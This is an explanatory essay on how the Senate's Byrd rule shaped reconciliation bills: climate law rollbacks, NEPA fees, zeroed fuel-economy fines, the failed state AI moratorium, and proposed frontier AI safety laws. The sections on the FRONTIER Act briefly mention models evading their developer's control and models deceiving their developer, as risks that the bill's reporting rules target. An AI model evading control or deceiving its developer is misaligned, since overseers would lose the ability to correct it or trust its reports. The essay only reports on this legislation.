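In June 2025 Republicans ran into the same limits that had shaped the Democrats' climate law. Their One Big Beautiful Bill Act extended President Trump's 2017 tax cuts and partly paid for them by cutting the Inflation Reduction Act. It also included an attempt to block state AI laws. The House had passed its version on May 22 by a single vote, according to ENR's *Senate Committee Advances Budget With Fast-Tracked NEPA Option*. In the Senate, Democrats challenged the text before the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, much as Republicans had challenged the Democrats' bill in 2022.

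### What Republicans could take back

Senator Capito, who had tried to strike EPA's $45 million in 2022, now chaired the committee responsible for the agency. Her text would have taken back the unobligated money of 25 programs from the 2022 law and repealed their authorizations, the sections of law that create the programs and set their terms. On June 19 Senate Democrats announced that MacDonough had accepted taking back the money but rejected repealing the authorizations, as Picon reported in *Parliamentarian rules against IRA, permitting provisions in megabill* (2025).

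Rescinding a program's funds saves money, but then deleting the text that describes the program saves nothing more. A CBO estimate in the Congressional Record (2025) shows the committee's rescissions lowering federal spending by about $5 billion over ten years.

The authorizations still matter because a later Congress can revive an unfunded program by appropriating money for it. If the authorization were repealed, that Congress would have to write the program again and, in a reconciliation bill, defend every definition under the Byrd rule. Most copies of the 2022 definition of greenhouse gases as "air pollutants" also stayed in the Clean Air Act because of MacDonough's advice. Democrats had been able to add those words only as a term of new spending, and Republicans could not remove them because doing so had no budget effect.

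She made one exception, for the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, and has not explained it publicly. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, told the Senate that Republicans had pushed for the repeal because they feared EPA would win its court case and suddenly have nearly $20 billion back. On that reasoning, the repeal could stop EPA from spending the money again, which would be a budget effect of a sort. But CBO estimated that the repeal and the rescission together would save only $19 million, none of it from repealing the text, so the exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of her advice.

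MacDonough also advised against repealing EPA's emission standards for cars from model year 2027 onward. Picon thought this was probably because the repeal had no direct budget effect. It did have an indirect one, since CBO had found in 2024 that stricter standards would raise the cost of the electric car credits. But the same bill was ending those credits, and the parliamentarian's office gives indirect effects little weight.

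Even a provision that raised money directly could fail. Senator Mike Lee wanted to require the sale of public land. Axios' *Parliamentarian tosses public lands sales, LNG permitting plans* (2025) reported that MacDonough had advised against that too. Lee cut the acreage by more than half and tried again. Four Republican senators publicly opposed the idea, so votes were a problem as well as the rule, and the final law does not include the sale.

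### Paying for a faster review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Reviews can take years, and opponents often sue over them. Under the original Senate text, a developer could pay 125% of the cost of preparing the review, and the agency would then have to finish a short assessment within 180 days or a full impact statement within a year. Courts would be largely unable to review the result. The House version went further and waived "all judicial and administrative review", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Major Changes Proposed for Regulations and Reviews as Part of Budget Reconciliation*.

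MacDonough objected only to the part about the courts. The committee deleted it and kept the fee and the deadlines, which became section 112 of NEPA. A developer sends a description of the project to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, which has 15 days to set the fee, according to CEQ's *Section 112 of NEPA*. If the agency expects an impact statement to cost $2 million, the developer pays $2.5 million and the statement is due within a year.

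This outcome is a little surprising under the merely incidental test, because CBO expected the fees to raise less than $500,000 over ten years, while faster reviews could matter a great deal to a pipeline or a mine. The best explanation is probably that the developer is paying for the deadline, which makes it a term of the fee. The limit on lawsuits would have taken a right away from other people, who were not paying or receiving anything.

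A similar proposal for natural gas exports supports this reading. It would have deemed a company's project to be in the public interest if the company paid a fee. The government normally has to make that finding on the merits, and MacDonough advised against the proposal. A fee could buy quicker service, but it could not replace the government's decision on the legal question.

Xan Fishman of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, said he did not expect reconciliation to bring "big meaningful improvements" in permitting (Picon, Downs and Brugger, *The latest megabill details on energy and environment*, 2025). He thought larger changes would need a bipartisan bill.

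### Fuel-economy standards without a penalty

Republicans had more success against the fuel-economy standards. Under a 1975 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the average miles per gallon (mpg) that each carmaker's new vehicles must reach. The House bill would have repealed the standards for cars from 2027. The Senate Commerce Committee kept the standards but changed the fine for missing them.

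Before adjustments for inflation, the calculation was:

fine = $5 × tenths of a mile per gallon below the standard × number of vehicles

A company that sold 500,000 cars and fell 2 mpg short would have owed 20 × $5 × 500,000, or $50 million. The notes in the U.S. Code show that the 2025 law replaced "$5" with "$0.00", so the same company would now owe nothing. The change also covers earlier model years for which NHTSA had not yet told the company what it owed, which in practice reaches back to 2022, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had paid the Treasury $190.7 million in these fines for 2019 and 2020.

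Senate Republicans had used the same technique in 2015 and 2017 against the requirement to buy health insurance. In both cases a simple majority could disable a mandate that it could not repeal, because only the amount of the penalty is a budget matter.

The standards still have some force without the fines. The law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* notes that many public companies have policies requiring them to obey the law, whether or not they face a fine. Carmakers also plan their models years ahead, and a future Congress could restore the fines without passing the whole statute again. It could presumably do so in a reconciliation bill, since restoring a fine raises revenue.

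However, the fine had always been partly a price for selling less efficient vehicles. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* notes that some carmakers preferred to pay it because they earned so much on those vehicles. For them, cutting the fine to zero removed the main reason to comply.

The Trump administration evidently thought the standards still mattered, because it then rewrote them. In September 2026 NHTSA signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which changes the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Regulators now expect new vehicles to average 34.9 mpg in 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). The Transportation Department says the change will cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300.

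Setting a fine to zero also works only where the fine is the main sanction. A carmaker cannot legally sell a new model in the United States without a certificate that it meets EPA's emission standards. Congress could have set EPA's fines to zero as well, but carmakers would still have needed the certificate.

### Did benefits in Republican districts protect the law?

Many supporters of the 2022 law expected it to be hard to repeal, because companies were building battery and solar factories in Republican districts and the members who represented them would be reluctant to vote against local jobs. Dozens of Republicans did ask their leaders to limit the cuts to the credits. In June 2025 nine House Republicans, led by Young Kim of California, asked the Senate to keep the tax credit for rooftop solar until 2028. They wrote that more than five million Americans had installed solar at home in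 the past 15 years, and that the total could reach ten million within another five.

Eight of the nine had already voted for a House bill that treated the credits more harshly than the Senate text. The ninth, Andrew Garbarino of New York, slept through the vote and said he would have supported the bill. It passed by one vote, so any of the eight could have stopped it by voting no. The final law ended the rooftop credit at the end of 2025.

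Reconciliation helps explain this. Because a majority usually puts everything into a single bill, a member who wanted to save a tax credit also had to vote against the tax cuts and the border money, and oppose the president. A separate vote on the credits might well have gone differently.

The Senate was more receptive. Senator John Curtis of Utah led a group that wanted to soften the cuts, and some of the changes were large. *Overview of Energy and Related Provisions in Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025), by the consultancy S2 Strategies, compares the House and Senate texts. The House would have required geothermal power and storage projects to begin construction within 60 days of the law's passage and to start operating before the end of 2028. The Senate let them begin construction as late as 2033 and still receive the full credit, and that version became law. Most of the manufacturing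 credit also survived.

The theory was partly right, but local benefits were not the only thing that mattered. Wind power is strongest in Republican states such as Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma, but it lost more support than geothermal power, which has far fewer plants. Republicans mostly kept support for the technologies they liked. Local investment seems to have helped some industries get better terms, but it did not lead any House member to vote against the bill.

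### Would mandates have lasted longer?

The record since 2025 only weakly supports the view that Democrats chose the wrong instrument and that regulations would have outlasted subsidies.

| Policy | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for wind, solar and electric cars | Tax credit | Congress ended them early in July 2025 |
| California's electric car rule | State mandate | Congress canceled the federal approval in May and June 2025 |
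| Fuel-economy standards | Federal mandate | Congress removed the fine in July 2025, and NHTSA weakened the standards in September 2026 |
| EPA's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles | Federal mandate | EPA repealed them in February 2026 |
| EPA's methane regulations for oil and gas | Federal mandate | EPA weakened them in April 2026 and proposed larger cuts in October |

The California case shows how quickly Congress can undo a mandate. EPA under President Biden had approved the state's Advanced Clean Cars II rule, which requires a rising share of new cars to be electric. Republicans used the Congressional Review Act to cancel that approval by simple majority. Senator Capito, who sponsored the resolution, called the rule a "job-killing electric vehicle mandate" during debate (*H.J. Res. 88*, Congressional Record, 2025). MacDonough had advised that the Congressional Review Act did not apply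 to such approvals, but the Republicans overruled her.

The federal regulations lasted seven months to a little over a year longer than the tax credits. Agencies had to write a new rule for each change, and opponents can ask a court to strike down the new rule. That is an advantage over the tax credits, which no court will restore. But an administration that dislikes a regulation can stop enforcing it long before the lawsuits end, and companies know this when they plan investments.

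All the federal mandates in the table also depended on an agency to set the limits. A fairer test would be a statute that set the limits itself, since an agency could not weaken them and repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress has never passed such a law for greenhouse gases from cars or power plants, so nobody knows how long one would last. The fuel-economy law suggests that it could stay on the books for decades and still lose its penalties in a budget bill. Democrats also lacked the votes to pass such a statute in 2022.

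### The effect on emissions

The REPEAT Project, whose projections for the 2022 law had been among the more optimistic, estimated in July 2025 that the new law would raise annual US emissions by about 190 million tonnes in 2030 and 470 million tonnes in 2035. Those increases equal roughly 3% and 7% of 2005 US emissions. The effect grows because wind and solar farms already under construction can still claim the credits, so the main loss comes from plants that developers would have started later.

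Rhodium Group looked at all the policy changes together, including the weaker regulations. In September 2025 it expected emissions in 2035 to be 26% to 35% below their 2005 level, compared with 38% to 56% in its forecast a year earlier. The two forecasts also assume different energy prices and electricity demand, so policy does not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is considerably larger than REPEAT's estimate for the budget law alone, which suggests that the loss of the regulations also matters a good deal.

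The reversal slows the decline in emissions, but neither forecast shows them rising above their 2005 level, because wind, solar and gas were already replacing coal before the 2022 law.

### How firm is the rule?

The limits on the 2025 bill held only because Republican leaders chose to accept them. If the presiding officer ignored the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, and ruled that a provision complied, opponents would need 60 votes to overturn the ruling. A majority could therefore put almost anything into a reconciliation bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune ruled out overriding the parliamentarian in June 2025, according to The American Prospect, and Senate committees rewrote or dropped the provisions she had rejected.

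Republicans were less restrained about how to measure the deficit. The Byrd rule's budget-window test depends on the baseline, the forecast against which estimators measure a provision's cost. Estimators normally assume that current law will take effect and expire as written. Much of the 2017 tax law was due to expire at the end of 2025, so on that baseline an extension would cost trillions of dollars. Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue even without new legislation.

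Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and is about to expire. Making it permanent fails the test without an offset when measured against current law, because it adds $100 billion to the deficit every year after the budget window, but passes when measured against current policy, because it adds nothing.

Republicans relied on section 312 of the Budget Act, which makes the Budget Committee the source of the estimates. In *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule* (2025), a statement from the Senate Budget Committee's minority, Democrats called this an "unprecedented abuse" and said that the parliamentarian had not resolved the question. The Senate backed the Republican approach on a party-line vote on June 30. A later majority could use the same method for climate policy by letting a clean energy credit expire at the end of one budget window and then making it permanent at no apparent cost.

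The same statement listed a Democratic challenge, still under review by MacDonough, to the limits on foreign suppliers in the section 45Y electricity credit. Those limits are in the enacted law. They determine who can claim the credit, so it would have been odd for them to fail the Byrd rule on the ground that they were not a term of it.

Republicans used reconciliation again in 2026 to give nearly $70 billion to the two main immigration enforcement agencies. Congress usually funds agencies through annual appropriations, but Democrats were demanding new restrictions on immigration agents, and a reconciliation bill could pass without their votes. MacDonough advised that several sections broke the Byrd rule, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*. The money for Customs and Border Protection, for example, paid for activities outside the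 responsible committee's jurisdiction.

The most politically awkward ruling concerned $1 billion for the Secret Service in connection with President Trump's planned White House ballroom. The provision failed on jurisdiction, although spending of that size clearly affects the budget. *Golden Ballroom Slush Fund Violates Byrd Rule, According to Senate Parliamentarian*, from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, explains that the provision was in the Judiciary Committee's part of the bill, while a project that large involves agencies under many other committees. Jurisdiction is one of the more mechanical tests, and redrafting could in principle have fixed the problem. The rulings did not stop the immigration bill as a whole, which the House cleared on June 9.

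MacDonough gave similarly unwelcome guidance on the SAVE America Act, a bill for stricter voter identification. On June 8, 2026, Trump demanded that Thune fire her "immediately." Thune refused. According to Roll Call, he told reporters, "We lose a few, we win a few," and said the Senate needed a fair referee. Thune could have replaced her, as majority leaders of both parties have done with earlier parliamentarians.

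Firing the parliamentarian might not have saved the voter bill. Thune also said that Republicans lacked the votes to pass it (Penley, *Thune pushes back on Trump's call to fire Senate parliamentarian*, 2026). Some Republicans have their own reasons to keep the rule, since a party that removes it will face budget bills without it when the other side wins. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, called the growing use of reconciliation for annual funding "a bad practice."

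Republicans planned another reconciliation bill for 2026 but postponed its budget resolution in August (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026). On November 18, Thune said it was still an "open question" whether they had the votes for a party-line defense package (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*, 2026).

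## The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws through a budget bill

Republicans also tried to use the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to stop states from regulating AI. Some 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to Stanford researchers cited by The Markup, a nonprofit news site. Business groups complained about following different rules in different states. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork." Congress could solve that problem by passing a law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption, but an ordinary preemption bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats.

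### The House's flat ban

The House bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The ban covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems." Automated decision systems included any computation based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

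The ban had narrow exceptions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), an early draft, did not exempt criminal laws, but the version that passed, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), did. Because that version joined its requirements with "and," it exempted a civil law only if the law's main purpose was to make AI easier to use and it also put no special burden on AI. Ordinary consumer protection laws do not have that purpose, so they were not exempt, although some supporters said that the ban spared general laws, such as those against fraud.

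The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly with AI. This money affected the budget, but the ban was not a condition of it, so the modernization would have cost the same without the ban.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025) that calling the ban a necessary term of this spending "strains credulity." He also thought the ban would fail the "merely incidental" test. State AI laws might change what federal agencies pay for AI products, but that effect is remote. The $15 minimum wage and the immigration plan of 2021 had much clearer effects on the budget, and both failed the test.

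### Turning the ban into a grant condition

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5. His version tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Congress had created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to help states extend high-speed internet to places that lacked it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program.

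| | House bill | Cruz's text of June 5 | Byrd rule test behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | $500 million for the Commerce Department's computers | $500 million for BEAD grants, which could now also pay for AI infrastructure | Both versions changed spending, but only Cruz's paid the governments whose laws it would block |
| Link between the money and the ban | None | States that enforced AI laws could get no new BEAD grants and could lose old ones | Term or condition: the ban had to help decide who received federal money |
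| How the ban would work | As a direct order to the states | Partly through the loss of grants | Merely incidental: the policy had to work through the spending |
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | None |

According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, Cruz rewrote the provision in anticipation of a ruling against the House version. But his first draft only partly replaced the ban with a funding condition. One subsection withheld grants from states that enforced AI laws, while the next still said that no eligible state "may enforce" such laws for ten years, whether or not it took any money. Every state was eligible for BEAD, so this was much the same ban as the House's with a grant penalty added. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the ban, argued in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that this version was unlikely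 to survive the Byrd rule.

Cruz then revised the text again so that the ban applied only to states that received a new commitment of BEAD money after the bill became law. He also renamed the "moratorium" a "temporary pause," although it would still last ten years.

Another change set aside $25 million of the new money for the federal government to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision get past the parliamentarian. Democratic staff said that CBO now estimated a small budget effect for individual parts of the section.

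### Two approvals in a week

On June 21, Senate Democrats announced that MacDonough had found the provision complied with the Byrd rule, according to MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025). Inside Global Tech called the ruling a surprise.

The provision spent $500 million and could have suspended AI laws across the country for a decade, while a minimum wage increase had failed despite a far larger budget effect. If the test were a simple comparison of budget effect with policy effect, the provision would have failed too. MacDonough's reasons are not public, but the best explanation is probably that the condition would bind only states that accepted a grant. Gould documented her office's preference for voluntary programs over mandates, and the same reasoning applies naturally to states.

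The approval therefore depended on whether states really had a choice. When the committee published the revised text on June 25, it said a state that turned down the new money "does not have to adhere to any of these conditions," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws." A voluntary program worth $500 million was very unlikely to do that, though a threat to the whole $42.45 billion might.

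Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examined the wording in *The AI Moratorium* (2025). They found that it reached the old money in two ways:

- The bill let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the pause, without limiting this to the new funds. A state that accepted a small new grant and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could lose its entire BEAD award.
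- A state that refused the new money was not completely safe either. If the department withdrew its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and then awarded the money again, the new award would come with the pause attached.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the bill would also affect money already committed to states. Her example was Utah, which requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. The federal government had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build its networks. On her reading, the bill would block those payments until Utah certified that it was complying with the pause, even if it wanted none of the new $500 million.

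Her reading was more alarming than Bullock and Arnold's because it meant that every state's older BEAD money was at immediate risk. The draft gave her reading some support, since it restricted all "amounts made available to carry out this section," and that section of the law governs the whole BEAD program.

MacDonough reopened her review that week. According to the Center for American Progress, Bloomberg reported on June 26 that she had told Cruz the text might break the Byrd rule and advised him to rewrite it. On June 27 Democrats announced her new advice that the provision complied "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million," according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

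This limit makes sense under the Byrd rule. Congress had appropriated the $42.45 billion four years earlier, so a new condition on that money would not have set the terms of any spending in the bill.

Cruz's committee changed the text the same day, but the argument continued. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported on June 30 that the two senators still disagreed about whether the old money was at risk. The last version, in the Congressional Record (2025), partly supports each of them. It applied the pause only to states that took some of the new $500 million, as Cruz said. But if one of those states broke the pause, the Commerce Department could still take back its "grant funds," and the text again did not specify which ones.

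### Could companies sue?

In a second paper, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock identified another defect. Under the text, no state receiving the money "may enforce" AI laws, which went further than taking the grant away from a state that enforced them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 contains a similar prohibition on state laws, and courts have let private companies sue to stop states from breaking it.

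An AI company could probably have used the pause in the same way. It could have asked a federal court to declare a state's law unenforceable if it expected the state to take action, or raised the pause as a defense if the state had already sued. Nothing in the text made the loss of grants the sole penalty, although some commentators thought that only the Commerce Department could enforce the pause.

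Arnold and Bullock accept that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a valid term of a grant. They argue that a company's right to sue cannot be one, because the company is not a party to the grant and could sue long after the state received the money. As a simple fix, they propose specifying that the government could enforce the pause only by denying or withdrawing the new BEAD funds.

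This argument is strong and fits MacDonough's advice on environmental reviews in the same bill, where she objected only to the limit on other people's lawsuits.

She does not appear to have ruled on this problem, and the version that Cruz brought to the floor still said "may enforce." The wording would have mattered to any state that regretted taking the money. A friendly administration could overlook a violation if only the Commerce Department could enforce the pause. But if companies could enforce it too, the state might be unable to use its own AI laws until the pause ended, even if the department chose not to act.

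### How little $500 million could buy

Because of the Byrd rule, the proposed national ban on state AI laws became a condition on federal funding, which states could decline. After the $25 million set-aside, states would have shared $475 million. If NTIA had divided this in the same proportions as the original BEAD money, Utah would have received about $3.5 million. Under MacDonough's final advice, Utah would have given up roughly that amount by keeping its AI laws. Under Cantwell's reading of the earlier text, it could have lost $317 million.

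The states that regulated AI most would have had the most reason to refuse the money. According to The Markup, California had 20 AI laws that the original moratorium threatened and 30 more proposals before its legislature. California was very unlikely to give all of that up for a small share of $475 million. States with few AI laws would have given up much less by accepting, but their acceptance would also have helped AI companies less, because a company operating nationwide would still have had to follow California's rules.

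Congress could have made the offer harder to refuse by adding much more new money, but that would have increased the deficit and taken money from other priorities in the bill. A vague threat to the old grants required no new spending, and uncertainty about the wording could still have made states cautious, especially since they were waiting for NTIA to approve their final plans and release most of their BEAD money.

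### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

The parliamentarian had conditionally approved the provision, so the main obstacle was now finding enough votes to keep it. Opponents could remove it by amendment with a simple majority, which would take only four Republicans if every Democrat voted in favor.

Opposition was unusually broad. In early June, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state lawmakers, along with one independent, signed a letter against the House version. Inside Privacy, another Covington blog, counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The Markup lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among them. Tying the ban to BEAD probably strengthened some of this opposition, because it gave governors who cared little about AI a reason to worry about rural broadband.

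Several Republicans in Congress also objected publicly to the provision, including Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, promised to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in, which was a serious threat because the House was so closely divided.

Blackburn announced a compromise with Cruz on June 29, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025). The compromise cut the pause from ten years to five, and a general law no longer had to be designed to help AI to qualify for an exception. It also named several protected subjects, including children's online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

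The protection covered these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. An AI company could have argued that almost any law it disliked imposed such a burden. A state that took the money would not have known which of its child safety laws it could enforce until a court decided.

The deal lasted about a day. During the vote-arama, Cruz told the Senate that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He said it would have passed easily, but "the other side backed out" a couple of hours earlier. Blackburn said the language had problems. She pointed out that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and on copying performers' voices and likenesses, and that the states had acted instead.

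Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate approve Blackburn's amendment to remove the whole section without a recorded vote. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. On July 1 the amendment passed 99 to 1, with Cruz voting for it and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz had already given up on the provision, so his allies had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. A few days earlier the outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans, and Cruz may well be right that the five-year version would have passed with Blackburn's support. The provision failed because Cruz lost the votes he needed, and nobody had to raise a point of order against it. But the Byrd rule had already made it much weaker than the House's ban.

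Supporters did not abandon the policy. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said after the vote, "We're still gonna work it." Supporters could attach the policy to other bills, including the annual defense bill, but those would generally need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that again tied broadband money to state AI laws. A photograph in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025) shows Cruz and Lutnick beside him at the signing. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), creates a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricts broadband funding for states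 that do not comply with the administration's AI policy. It does not ban states from enforcing their AI laws.

The funding restriction covers BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which is left over after states pay to build networks. States can lose access to it if the Commerce Department considers their AI laws "onerous." Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, which opposed the order, said the order held $21 billion "hostage," according to trade reporting reposted on longform.social. That is about half of the original program and 42 times the new money in Cruz's proposal.

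The order targets a narrower group of laws than the moratorium did. Telecompetitor's *Trump administration to states* reports that it asks officials to identify state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or force AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Safety reporting laws for frontier AI companies could fall into the second category, depending on how the administration reads the First Amendment. The Commerce Department had 90 days to review state laws, so its report was due in March 2026, according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*.

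The Byrd rule does not apply to executive orders, so Trump could try to attach an AI condition to the old BEAD money, which MacDonough had told Cruz to leave alone. But an agency can impose only the conditions that its statute allows, and Congress had dropped a proposal to add this condition five months earlier. A state would therefore have a reasonable argument if the Commerce Department withheld its money. The administration could reply that the 2021 law already gives NTIA some discretion over unspent grants, and a court might give little weight to a provision that senators abandoned for political reasons.

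Much also depends on how "onerous" is defined. The same trade report predicted that states would press Lutnick and NTIA to define it narrowly and let most AI laws stand.

An early response in Congress was the *SUCCESS for BEAD Act*, from Republican senators Capito and Roger Wicker. It would let states spend the leftover money on grants to support their broadband projects. Fierce Network's *New Senate bill wants to secure BEAD non-deployment funds* gives stronger networks and worker training as examples. Writing those uses into law would presumably make it harder for the Commerce Department to withhold the money over AI. But unlike Cruz's proposal, theirs is an ordinary bill that opponents can filibuster.

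## Frontier AI safety rules and AI taxes measured against the rule

The year after the state AI moratorium failed, members of both parties proposed that the federal government regulate the most capable models itself. Two of their proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, consist mostly of mandates, so a reconciliation bill could include very little of either. A reconciliation bill could probably include a tax with a lower rate for developers that accept independent audits, but a developer could legally refuse the audit and pay the full rate.

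### What the two bills would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional duties.

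| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and register with the government |
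| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organization to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

A safety framework is a company's documented plan for managing catastrophic risks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

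The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. The licensed organization must judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organizations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

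The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum fine for most other violations would be $1 million a day.

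In return, developers would get one national set of rules on these subjects. The bill would preempt state catastrophic-risk requirements for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect minors, apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office.

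Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. Three other members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act that day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Sara Jacobs, describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers much like those in the FRONTIER Act. The two proposals differ most clearly on state law. Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling," so states could adopt stronger rules.

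### How each part would fare

No parliamentarian has ruled on either proposal. The results below are therefore predictions based on how similar provisions have fared.

| Provision | Likely result in a reconciliation bill | Reason | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Out | They are duties on private companies and have no direct effect on federal money | The plain clean electricity standard, which Democrats replaced with payments in 2021 |
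| Independent audits | Out as a duty, but possible as a condition of a tax rate or grant | The developer pays an auditor, so nothing passes through the Treasury | The wage conditions on clean energy tax credits |
| Incident reports | Out, unless the government needs them to calculate a tax or payment | A duty to report has no budget effect of its own | The methane reporting rules |
| Corrective orders | Out | They direct how a company runs its business | The $15 minimum wage |
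| Emergency powers | Out | Stopping a model matters far more than any fine for disobeying | The limit on lawsuits over environmental reviews, which Republicans dropped in 2025 |
| Civil penalties | Out if they enforce a new duty, but Congress could probably change an existing penalty | New fines would be incidental to the duty they enforce | The fuel-economy fine, which Congress cut to zero |
| Preemption | Out as a direct order, but possible as a condition of new grants | Blocking state laws has only a remote effect on the budget | The 2025 moratorium |
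| Money for a federal AI security office | In | It is federal spending | EPA's grants and its $18 million for electricity emissions |

The mandates fail for much the same reason. Developers would spend a good deal on frameworks and audits, but that money would go to their own staff and private auditors. The new Under Secretary would also need staff, but the bill appropriates no money, so that cost would depend on later spending bills. The bill's only fee is for registration, and the government could charge only enough to run the registry. The ban on developing frontier models without registering plainly matters more than the fee, so the registry would probably fail the merely incidental test.

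Congress could collect some of the same information through a tax. If it taxed the computing power companies use to train models, the tax agency would need to know who trained a large model, when and at what cost. Requirements to report those facts would be terms of the tax. Unless the tax rate somehow depended on whether a model had deceived its developer, a duty to report such incidents would still violate the Byrd rule, because the reports would not affect the amount owed.

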